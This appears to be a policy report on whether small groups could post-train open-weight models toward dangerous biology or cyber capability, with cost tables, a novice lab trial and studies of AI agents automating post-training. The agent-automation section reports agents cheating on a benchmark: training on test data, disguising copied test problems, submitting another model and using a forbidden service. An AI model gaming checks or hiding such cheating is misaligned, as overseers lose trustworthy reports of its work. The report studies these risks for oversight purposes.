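OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, removing hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, and using about half as much of several other biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. After both were trained to stop refusing, they performed about equally well on biology. Halving a subject's data evidently leaves enough to learn from. The halving was a much weaker measure than the thorough filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, so the two results don't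 conflict.

Filtering is unlikely to work as well for cybersecurity, because an attacker's skills overlap so much with ordinary programming and the general ability to carry out long tasks. It also cannot help with models that companies have already published, so a treaty's inspectors would still have to deal with every unfiltered model that someone had saved.

### From test scores to a laboratory

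All these biology tests are indirect measures of what a novice could do with a model's help. By the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, frontier models were outperforming experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and solving problems in the laboratory. If such scores carried over to practice, novices with a model should do much better at laboratory work than novices without one.

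Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and one group could also use language models. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed the core sequence of tasks.

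The models made no detectable difference to the overall success rate. In the group with models, 5.2 per cent succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group without, or about four people compared with five. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with a model and 55.3 per cent without. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

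The trial is good evidence that models of that generation did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a summer, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. A trial would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as this one had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent.

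The models in the trial came from the same period as o3, which the further-trained gpt-oss roughly matched. The result is therefore mildly reassuring about gpt-oss, and about what a group could have built from open weights in 2025. It applies less well to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which are a year newer. It also doesn't cover people with some laboratory training, who might be better at spotting a model's mistakes but would still count as novices under OpenAI's definition.

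Cyber tests are closer to the real activity than biology tests are, since an exploit that works on a copy of Firefox is a real exploit. But they usually lack an opponent. The Last Ones, for example, has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The gap between test and practice is therefore probably narrower for hacking than for biology, where a person still has to carry out the model's advice.

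## How many people and how much money have these routes taken?

Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's staff and training methods when they tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, so we can learn little from their experiment about the smallest team that could do such work. Better evidence comes from companies and universities that trained someone else's open-weight model to be better at maths or programming and published their methods. None sought a dangerous capability, but much of the engineering is the same.

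### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

DeepSeek published an unusually full account of what R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, cost to make. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made R1 from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3. The company first applied RL directly to the base model, without any worked examples, and rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check. This produced R1-Zero, whose average score on the AIME maths competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during the run.

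R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix these problems, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it into R1 in four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples, a round of RL, fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of RL.

A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the chips and hours. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, with the same speed at the relevant arithmetic but slower links between chips. Preparing the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 more GPU-hours. In total,

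101,000 + 41,000 + 5,000 = 147,000 GPU-hours

which DeepSeek prices at $2 each, or $294,000.

To compare this with pretraining, we have to convert hours into FLOP. That requires a figure for utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful arithmetic. An H800 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If utilisation was 20 per cent, the total was

147,000 × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 10²³ FLOP

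DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a medical study that tested the model. By the usual formula, pretraining took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

so all the training that turned the base model into R1-Zero and R1 added about 3 per cent.

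The assumed 20 per cent utilisation is probably too high. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active weight, and training on it takes about 6 more. Even if attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, the run needed only about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, which would put utilisation near 4 per cent. Such low utilisation is plausible in RL because chips generating text spend much of their time moving weights in and out of memory.

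Chip-hours matter more than FLOP to a group's budget, because the group pays for a chip whether or not the chip is busy. Khatri and colleagues' estimate for R1-Zero implies that pretraining took about 2.7 million GPU-hours, so the 147,000 hours equal about 5.5 per cent of pretraining. The low utilisation suggests that better software could make the same training much cheaper.

The dollar comparison is less certain. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the base model's cost at about $6 million, 20 times that of R1. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

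The $294,000 covers chip rental for the successful runs, but not salaries or DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion weights. When the Allen Institute post-trained Olmo 3, trial and error during development took over 91 per cent of the computing. If DeepSeek needed a similar share, its full chip bill would exceed $3 million.

It also leaves out the work people did on the data. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style and checked the examples that a model then wrote by imitating theirs. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming competition problems. Their official tests weren't public, so it had an earlier model write new ones and checked them against solutions known to be right or wrong. For the last round of RL, it assembled 66,000 pairs of answers to train a model that scores helpfulness to users, and 106,000 labelled examples to train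 another that scores safety.

A small group might not need all of this. About a third of the chip time went into R1 rather than R1-Zero, yet R1 scored only two points higher on AIME and four points lower on PhD-level science questions. The largest gain, from 24.7 to 87.6 per cent, was on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model answers everyday requests. But the score on a test of editing existing code also rose, from 12 to 53 per cent, so some of the extra work made the model's skills easier to use.

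DeepSeek's team was large, with nearly 200 people named on the R1 paper. The company had also built the base model itself, so its engineers already knew how to run it on hundreds of chips. R1's cost shows that many organisations could afford the chips for this stage, but a newcomer might not have been able to do the work.

### Projects that started with someone else's weights

The cheapest training run comes from an academic project, *s1*, in which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers written by Google's Gemini. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which costs about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour.

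Most of the effort went into choosing the 1,000 questions. The researchers gathered 59,029 from 16 sources and had Gemini answer them all. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then drew from 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long reasoning. Choosing 1,000 at random gave a much worse model, while training on all 59,000 was not substantially better than training on the selected 1,000. Only 53.6 per cent of the chosen answers were correct. The model seems to have learned how to reason at length more than any particular facts, which fits the view that such training draws out ability the base model already has.

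*NousCoder-14B* describes an RL project on a similar scale, in which the start-up Nous Research trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 24,000 programming problems, using 48 of NVIDIA's B200 chips for four days. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so this was roughly 10,600 H100-hours, or $21,000. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, rose by seven percentage points. VentureBeat reported the company's claim that the model, released in January 2026, matched or beat several larger proprietary systems.

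*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project, in which 22 people at the start-up Prime Intellect built the model of that name from the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion weights. The work, including experiments with different settings, took two months on a cluster of 512 H200s, which are H100s with more memory. Renting the cluster for the entire time at $2 per GPU-hour would have cost about $1.5 million, which is within the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues gave their imagined adversary.

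The team began by fine-tuning on about 217 billion tokens, then used RL on problems in maths, coding, science, logic, web research and software engineering. Each RL step took 480 chips about 25 minutes and produced 4,096 attempts, using 200 GPU-hours at a cost of $400. At first, chips that had finished their attempts sat idle until the slowest one finished. The team changed the software to start new attempts immediately and to update the weights while other attempts were still running. Without those mid-attempt updates, each step took more than twice as long. Scores were still rising when the team stopped training.

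Z.ai, which developed the same base model, had also post-trained it. A team of about two dozen outsiders made INTELLECT-3 from the published weights. It scored higher than Z.ai's version on all six tests that Senghaas and colleagues report, by between one and eight points.

But Z.ai had also released a newer model, GLM-4.6, which beat INTELLECT-3 on five of the six tests. GLM-4.6 has more than three times as many weights and costs more to run, but a group that wanted only the highest scores would have done better to download it than to spend two months training the older model.

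The most ambitious of these projects comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has about 1 trillion weights. Cursor first trained it on a large amount of code, then used RL on tasks that imitated real sessions in its editor. On CursorBench, a test drawn from its own engineers' work, the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 per cent. Among the closed models Cursor tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 63.9.

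Cursor trained for the tasks and tools that this test uses, so the test overstates the model's ability. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software faults, Composer 2 scored 73.7 per cent, hardly more than the 73.0 that Moonshot reports for the unmodified base. Composer 2 clearly improved on the base in Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line. The report credits a team rather than listing authors, but *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) cites it with nine names followed by "et al.".

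The table puts these projects next to DeepSeek-R1. Costs are for chips only, at $2 per H100-hour.

| Model and its base | People named | Chips and time | Chip cost | Result | Compared with leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B (January 2025), from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 10 | 16 H100s, 26 minutes | $14 | AIME: 26.7% to 56.7% | 18 points behind OpenAI's o1 |
| INTELLECT-3 (late 2025), from GLM-4.5-Air base | 22 | 512 H200s, two months | up to $1.5 million | LiveCodeBench: 69.3%, against 61.5% for Z.ai's version | 4 points behind GLM-4.6, an open-weight model |
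| NousCoder-14B (January 2026), from Qwen3-14B | one main author, three named helpers | 48 B200s, four days | $21,000 | LiveCodeBench: 60.8% to 67.9% | about 5 points behind GLM-4.6, though the test settings may differ |
| Composer 2 (March 2026), from Kimi K2.5 | more than nine | B300s in three regions, time unknown | unknown | Terminal-Bench: 47.3% to 61.7% | 5 points behind GPT-5.4 in Cursor's test, 13 behind OpenAI's own figure |
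| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), from DeepSeek's own V3 | nearly 200 | 512 H800s, about 278 hours | $294,000 | AIME: 15.6% to 79.8% | 5 points ahead of o1 |

Chip costs vary by a factor of 100,000, but the number of people varies far less. None of the four outside teams produced a model that beat the best models overall. Composer 2 came closest, but only in programming. It also had the strongest base model, which fits the pattern that a better base model helps more than a better training run.

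The sample is biased because teams whose training fails rarely publish, and those that succeed choose which test results to report. The table is therefore better evidence of what a capable team can do than of how often one succeeds. It also covers only training, and the clearest example of the inference route is still Land's puzzle-solving system, which one person built.

### Why author counts mislead

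An author list can include people a smaller project would not need. DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, safe and readable as well as good at reasoning. It also had three experts list words such as "wait" and "mistake" to count how often the model corrected itself. That analysis was useful research, but someone who only wanted the model could leave it out.

The s1 paper has ten authors, but the hands-on team was probably closer to five people. According to a footnote, two authors started the project and worked on almost every part of it, and three others helped to collect questions, build the data or choose its size. The footnote lists no task for the remaining five, who may have given advice, funding or access to chips.

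INTELLECT-3 has 22 authors, who also wrote software for RL on large clusters and a system that runs thousands of untrusted programs at once. They published their training software, recipe and RL environments. An RL environment is a set of tasks together with the tools the model may use and the program that scores its attempts. A second team could reuse much of this work and would presumably need fewer people.

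Author lists leave out some of the labour behind these projects. The largest part is pretraining the base model, which every project in the table depended on other people to do. Projects also use training software that others wrote. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL setup made almost entirely from public parts. Training runs on Miles, a package built on an earlier one called slime. Miles uses Megatron-LM to update the weights, SGLang to generate attempts and Ray to coordinate the machines. Each of these packages has its own developers, and anyone can download it.

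Counting a team's people and spending also leaves out the labour behind its data. Senghaas and colleagues took their maths problems from four public collections, and most of their fine-tuning examples from datasets in which DeepSeek's R1 had written the reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues used Gemini to write their solutions and Anthropic's Claude to mark other models' attempts. A few years earlier, they would have had to pay specialists to do that work.

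NousCoder-14B looks most like the work of one person. Nous Research published the model with first-person acknowledgements that thank a mentor, two other named colleagues and the rest of the team. The acknowledgements also thank Together AI and Agentica for explaining their method for training an earlier model, and two cloud companies for free computing. One person may have led the project, but with experienced colleagues to ask and a detailed example to follow.

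To estimate how many people a new group would need, we have to separate the existing work it can download from the work it must repeat. Software, data and published recipes need no further work from their creators. Those creators would probably not know that the group existed, so an inspector who interviewed them would learn nothing about it. But a mentor has to advise the group directly, so they would know about the project and could report it.

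### Renting the engineering

A group can also pay a company to do the engineering. In October 2025, Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, launched Tinker, a service for training open-weight models. Users write a program on an ordinary computer, and Thinking Machines runs the training on its own chips. According to The Decoder, the service handles resource management, scheduling and hardware failures, and users can switch to another base model by changing one line of text.

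Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, lists the four basic commands, which generate attempts from the model, calculate how each adjustable number should change, make the change, and save the result. An RL run repeats the first three, and the user's own program scores the attempts. Users can download the trained version of supported open-weight models.

According to InfoQ (2025), earlier services offered less control than Tinker because they focused on particular kinds of training or hid the details. On Tinker, users can try a new training method without managing any machines.

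Tinker customers can leave Thinking Machines to do much of the work that Prime Intellect's engineers had to do themselves. Those engineers had to connect 64 servers with a fast network, test it before every run and track down faulty parts that slowed everything else. They also had to split the model across many chips and keep the copies that generated attempts up to date with the copy in training. When the standard software stopped getting faster as they added machines, they wrote their own code to divide the work.

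The group still has to decide what the model should learn, choose a base model, collect problems of suitable difficulty, write the scoring program and pick the settings. If the task involves running code or using tools, it also has to provide a safe place for the model to do so. Then it has to read the model's attempts to check whether the model has learned the task or the score is rising for the wrong reason. The company's public collection of training recipes, the Tinker Cookbook, helps with common cases but not with judging a new one.

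Tinker trains only low-rank adapters, which lets several customers share the same chips, whereas Cursor updated every weight of Kimi K2.5.

PYMNTS's *AI Startup Thinking Machines Unveils ‘Tinker’ to Cut AI Training Costs* lists Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research among Tinker's early users, with experiments in maths, chemistry and RL. These groups have plenty of expertise, so their success would not show that beginners can use the service well. But the chemistry work suggests that a group whose main knowledge is in another science may no longer need specialists in large clusters. A group with a dangerous aim would have to run its work on another company's machines, and that company could refuse the job.

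### Do these projects still need large, skilled teams?

There are good reasons to doubt that a handful of people could bring a strong open-weight model up to a dangerous threshold. Large RL runs are unstable, and much of the skill in managing them comes from experience. Somebody also has to build the environments, and in many subjects only an expert can tell whether an answer is right.

The reports support the first of these concerns. Cursor found that replacing exact division with a faster approximation in one low-precision operation made training break down after about a hundred RL steps. At Prime Intellect, the software that generated attempts and the software that trained on them could assign quite different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. If uncorrected, this mismatch could crash a run several days in. At $400 and 25 minutes a step, losing three days of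 training would cost about $70,000.

However, both teams have published their solutions to these problems. Prime Intellect ignores any token on which the two probabilities differ too much. Kimi K2.5 activates only some of its parts for each token, and Cursor makes the training software activate the same parts that the generating software did. Another team can copy these solutions in a few days, whereas the first team may have spent weeks finding the cause. But new base models and chips will bring new faults, so published solutions reduce the need for experts but don't remove it.

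The table is weaker evidence than it seems about the role of tacit skill, the know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Every team in it came from a leading university or a company that specialises in AI, so it shows that five or twenty such people are enough, but not whether the same number of ordinary programmers would be. A better test would be to give the published recipes to people who had never done this work and record how many succeeded.

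Some of that skill lies in watching the model. During training, Composer 2 began to put long passages of reasoning into code comments, and at times stopped using any tool except the command line. Cursor's staff noticed and sometimes added new rewards to correct such behavior. A less attentive team could have trained for days on a score that no longer measured what the team wanted.

Building environments looks expensive in Cursor's report. The company's system manages hundreds of thousands of simulated computers in each cluster, each able to run a full programming environment. But Cursor wanted training to match what customers of its commercial product would see. A group with one purpose could accept cruder environments. It could also use existing ones from Prime Intellect's public library, which gained more than 500 within a few months. INTELLECT-3 used only a small part of that library.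 For cybersecurity, a group can adapt existing exercises, as OpenAI did with its 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

The need for subject experts is harder to dismiss, because the table contains little evidence about it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the key inputs for reasoning are hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing, rather than large amounts of human annotation. That holds in maths and programming, where a program can check the answers, and the projects in the table made most of their measured gains in those two subjects.

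Training can go wrong without a reliable check. When DeepSeek used a trained model to score how helpful answers were, the score kept rising while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek therefore used this kind of reward only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of RL. It could spot the problem because it could compare the score with an objective test. In laboratory biology, that comparison would require people who know the work, and perhaps experiments.

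Team size is also hard to separate from the size of the base model. NousCoder-14B, which one person seems to have led, started from a model with 14 billion weights, while INTELLECT-3 started from one with 106 billion and Composer 2 from one with a trillion. The open-weight models closest to dangerous thresholds are the largest ones, such as Kimi K3, which is too big for a single server. Even a short training run on it requires engineering that NousCoder-14B mostly did not need. A rented training service would help only if it offered a base model that strong and accepted the job.

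For subjects where a program can check the answers, such as hacking, the published projects suggest that a team of roughly five to twenty-five experienced people could be enough, with a chip budget between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars. The lower end assumes that the team can reuse public software and environments and makes few costly mistakes. Biology would take the same engineers plus specialists to write the problems and judge the answers, and no project in the table shows how many specialists would be enough.

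## Can AI agents do the post-training themselves?

The estimate of five to twenty-five experienced people assumes that people do all the work. An AI agent, a model with software that lets it run programs and search the web for hours without help, can now do some of it. A group that delegates post-training to an agent might need fewer engineers, or engineers who know less.

### One chip and ten hours

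*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested how well AI agents can post-train a model on their own. Each agent got a small base model, one benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours on an H100 GPU with internet access. The agent got no starter code, training data or recommended settings, and nobody answered its questions. It could run the benchmark's scoring program while it worked.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion weights) on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. The agent found a public dataset, filtered out examples that matched the test and wrote a training program. Its first attempt, on about 203,000 examples, was 38 per cent complete after almost six hours, so it cut the data to 20,000 examples and started again. The trained model failed to load because a file was missing. The agent fetched the file and used the remaining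 time for another round of training. The score rose from 0 to 37.3 per cent, and the calls to Opus 4.5 cost $4.62.

The full test uses four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and seven benchmarks, which makes 28 pairs. Rank and colleagues average each benchmark over the four models, then combine the seven averages with weights in proportion to

1 ÷ (score of the developers' own post-trained version − score of the base model)

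Closing the whole gap on any benchmark therefore adds the same amount to the overall score, about 6.2 points. In a plain average, closing the 84-point gap on function calling would count about three times as much as closing the 27-point gap on the AIME maths competition.

Agents may not train on the test questions, change the scoring program, or train or submit any model except the one provided. A separate AI model reads the code from each run. If it flags a run for using test data or another model, that run gets the base model's score.

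### From 10 to 39 per cent

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, scored 9.9 per cent. Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1, and Opus 4.6 led the original results in March 2026 with 23.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has since scored 36.2, and in November *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 39.0 for a system of several cooperating agents. The versions of the four models that their own developers post-trained score 51.1.

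The base models score 7.5 before any post-training, but that is a poor baseline because they often put their answers in the wrong format. With a few worked examples in the prompt, they score 18.1, still without post-training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily, just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model shown examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Trained by the TrainExplorer system | Developers' version |
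|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
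| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Weighted score | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

Opus 4.6's entire lead over the base models prompted with examples comes from one benchmark, function calling, in which a model has to write a correctly formatted command to another piece of software. On the other six benchmarks together, ten hours of training by Opus 4.6 did no better than putting examples in the prompt. The TrainExplorer system beat the prompted base models on all seven. Measured from the prompted base models' score of 18.1, Opus 4.6 closed about 15 per cent of the gap to the developers' versions, and TrainExplorer closed about 63 per cent.

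Some of the later scores come from a version of the test that its maintainers hardened against cheating in July 2026. The change probably explains little of the rise, because agents in both the original and later results scored about the same in each. GPT-5.4, for instance, went from 20.2 to 19.0.

TrainExplorer ran on GLM-5.2, one of the open-weight models in AISI's July cyber evaluation, so a group could run such an agent without permission from a company selling access to a closed model. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 with Anthropic's ordinary Claude Code scaffold and about seven points more with the TrainExplorer scaffold. In TrainExplorer, a planning agent picks methods to try from a library of more than 300 research papers. Other agents propose a change, carry it out and analyse the result. They alter only one part of the training process at a time so that they can trace the effect of each change.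 With Claude Code alone, agents mostly kept adjusting their first approach.

TrainExplorer's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain, because TrainExplorer keeps whichever trained model scored highest on the benchmark itself. This favours models that happen to suit those particular questions. Other agents can use the scoring program this way too, but a system that tries more varied approaches may benefit more. Even if there were no lead, an open-weight agent would still be about as good at this task as a leading closed one from the same year.

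### Putting the engineer's experience into files and weights

Specialists are valuable partly because of habits they learned from failed runs. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote such habits down as instructions for an agent. The agent must do a small trial before a full training run, check that its examples match the format of the test, read 15 randomly chosen answers after each round, and record what it tried. These instructions raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2 to 26.9. DeepSeek V4-Flash, a weaker agent, gained twice as much, going from 12.1 to 19.6.

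The right tool can help an agent even more. On its own, Z.ai's older model GLM-4.7 scored 7.5, no better than the untrained base models. When *ANDES* (2026) gave it a tool that generates training examples aimed at the weaknesses of the model being trained, its score rose to 33.4.

Developers can also train the skill into an agent's weights. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned published research into 281 practice tasks and had frontier models attempt them. They kept 324 sessions in which the model worked sensibly and improved its target, then fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion weights on them. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen agent completed at least one training run in only 15 of the 28 pairs. Afterwards it did so in all 28, and its score rose from 13.1 to 30.0. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 in the same set-up, which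 used a weaker chip than the official test and supplied many useful datasets in advance.

The fine-tuned agent remained weak at competition maths. The practice tasks included many hard maths problems, but the frontier models rarely improved their target models on them, so few sessions were worth copying.

### Narrow wins, low costs and cheating

Agents have beaten developers on narrow targets since the original test. In that test, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 to 89 per cent on function calling, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. An agent also trained SmolLM3 to 91 per cent, compared with 84 for Hugging Face's own version, although Hugging Face had trained that model to use tools. On science questions, an agent trained Gemma to 33 per cent, compared with 31 for Google's version, a small difference on a test where guessing gives 25.

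The 89 per cent figure also needs some caution. Across 12 function-calling runs, GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the test questions, which are stored online under the label "train". It did this with three of the four base models. The later results are more convincing because they don't depend on one good run. TrainExplorer averaged 92 per cent on function calling across all four models, compared with 85 per cent for the developers' versions.

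In each case the agent could ignore everything except one test, as a group that wants a single capability could.

The work is also cheap. Rank and colleagues put chip rental at up to $30 per pair, or $840 for all 28. Calls to Opus 4.6 added $600 to $750, while calls to GPT-5.2, which scored only about two points lower, added less than $35. These sums appear to cover all 28 pairs, so each trained model would cost about $30 to $60 in total.

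The agents often cheated, although the instructions forbade it. In a later round of runs, Rank and colleagues found 23 cases of training on test material, 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model and submitted the developer's finished version instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service, then did so about four and a half hours later, possibly because the rule was no longer in its working memory.

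A group with its own aims would mind only some of this rule-breaking. Starting from the developer's finished version, for instance, breaks the rules of the test but is sensible in practice. Training on the test questions would be a problem for the group, because it produces a high score without the ability that the score is supposed to measure. Unless somebody notices, the group will believe that its model is capable when it isn't.

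Better software can prevent much of the cheating. In *RSI-Master*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight Kimi K3 in several scaffolds. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, 32.9 per cent of the submitted experiments broke the rules, compared with 8.2 per cent with Claude Code. Limiting the agents to a fixed set of recorded operations cut these rates to 10.5 and 4.7 per cent. Their own system, which adds separate agents to review the evidence, had no recorded violations. An AI model did the initial audit and people rechecked only the cases it flagged, so some violations may have gone unnoticed.

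### Does it work on larger models?

PostTrainBench tests the part of post-training that is easiest to automate. Each run uses at most ten chip-hours, whereas INTELLECT-3 used about 740,000 over two months on 512 chips. In the original test, nearly all the agents relied on fine-tuning. Only Anthropic's models tried RL, always after fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 used RL in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent. The results are therefore little evidence of whether an agent could manage an RL run lasting weeks on hundreds of chips.

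Du and colleagues provide some evidence from a larger model. They gave their system the 35-billion-weight base version of Qwen3.5, eight NVIDIA H20 chips and 12 hours, then compared the result with Alibaba's post-trained version.

| Benchmark | Trained by agents | Alibaba's version |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 41.2% | 37.4% |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 35.9% | 34.4% |
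| Competition maths (AIME 2026) | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| Clinical assistance (HealthBench Professional) | 38.9% | 47.7% |
| Expert academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11.0% | 12.6% |

The lead in competitive programming is seven problems out of 182. Du and colleagues also tested both models with a single answer per problem and with settings they chose themselves, which may not suit Alibaba's version. The agents could use two stronger models, DeepSeek V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, so some of the improvement may come from distillation. Still, the agents came fairly close to a professional team's result using 96 chip-hours, which would cost $192 at $2 per chip-hour.

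The models that matter most for dangerous thresholds are much larger than this Qwen model. Kimi K3 has 80 times as many weights. Du and colleagues had also connected the training and inference software in advance, so their agents chose what to run on a working system. Prime Intellect's engineers had to build such a system and keep it running.

Trial and error also costs more on a large system. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, only 19 per cent of GPT-5.4's 586 rounds of training improved the model it was training, compared with 49 per cent of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's 202. Wasting four rounds in five is affordable when each uses part of a day on one chip, but at INTELLECT-3's $400 per RL step, the same failure rate would quickly exhaust a small group's budget.

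None of PostTrainBench's seven targets is a dangerous capability. The 13 further tests used by Du and colleagues come slightly closer. One is a multiple-choice test that stands in for hazardous biological knowledge, and another covers knowledge of cyber threats. For each test, their agents trained a separate copy of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The trained models beat the base model on all 13 tests and Alibaba's post-trained version on seven. On law exam questions, the trained model scored 32 per cent, twice the score of Alibaba's version. This fits the expectation that easy gains remain in subjects that developers neglected, but choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work.

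### Fewer people, or less skilled ones?

Agents can now find and clean data, write the training program, choose settings, fix software errors, and compare the results of successive runs. They do all of this without help when the model is small and a test for measuring results already exists. Someone who can rent a chip and describe the goal in a paragraph can therefore get work done that until recently required experience in training models.

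For small projects, AI agents reduce the skill needed more than the number of people. One person seems to have led NousCoder-14B, so an agent could hardly make that team smaller, but it could let someone with much less experience do a similar job. However, none of these studies gave the tools to beginners, who may not recognise a bad result.

Agents could replace more people on larger teams. Much of the work on INTELLECT-3 went into data, environments and repeated experiments, which are close to what agents already do. If agents took over most of that work, the team might need only the engineers who run the cluster. But no study has compared teams of different sizes with and without agents, and nobody has shown that an agent can keep hundreds of chips working together through a long RL run.

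Du and colleagues added a human expert to one of their runs. The agents had stopped improving on AIME 2025 at 23.3 per cent. After the expert suggested a new direction, they reached 26.7 per cent in under two hours, while a run without the advice did not improve. But AIME has only 30 questions, so the gain was one more correct answer, which could easily be luck.

In all these experiments, people chose the goal and supplied the test that defined success. For hacking, where existing exercises can serve as the test, one or two competent programmers with a good agent might now manage a small project that used to need a specialist. In biology, agents may replace some of the engineers, but no study has shown that they can replace the subject experts.

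## How many more people would an agreement have to cover?

Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty with estimates of how many people have each level of AI skill, from the few who could direct a frontier training run to the millions with basic technical knowledge. If small groups can reach a dangerous threshold without pretraining, inspectors would also have to watch less skilled people. How far down the skill scale they would have to look depends on how close the best open-weight models already are to that threshold.

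### From 150 people to tens of millions

The smallest figure comes from David Luan, who ran Amazon's artificial general intelligence lab until he left the company, as GeekWire reported. In a 2025 interview, he estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people to spend a huge computing budget on a frontier model. This is one manager's opinion about who should lead such a training run, which takes many more people to carry out.

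| Group | Estimate by Scher and colleagues | Increase over the group above |
|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust to develop a frontier model | under 150 | |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | about 5,000 | at least 33 times |
| People who attend top AI conferences | about 70,000 | 14 times |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions or tens of millions | about 70 to 700 times, if the number is 5 to 50 million |

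To reach the figure of 5,000, Scher and colleagues started with the authors and contributors that six developers had named for their models. These were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 1.5, Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, in that order:

470 + 1,135 + 559 + 199 + 177 + 168 = 2,708

They then nearly doubled the total to allow for other companies, including Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail for such a count. The result is only a rough guide, because Google's list alone makes up 42 per cent of the sum and companies differ in whom they credit. The lists also miss people who have left the companies but still have the skills.

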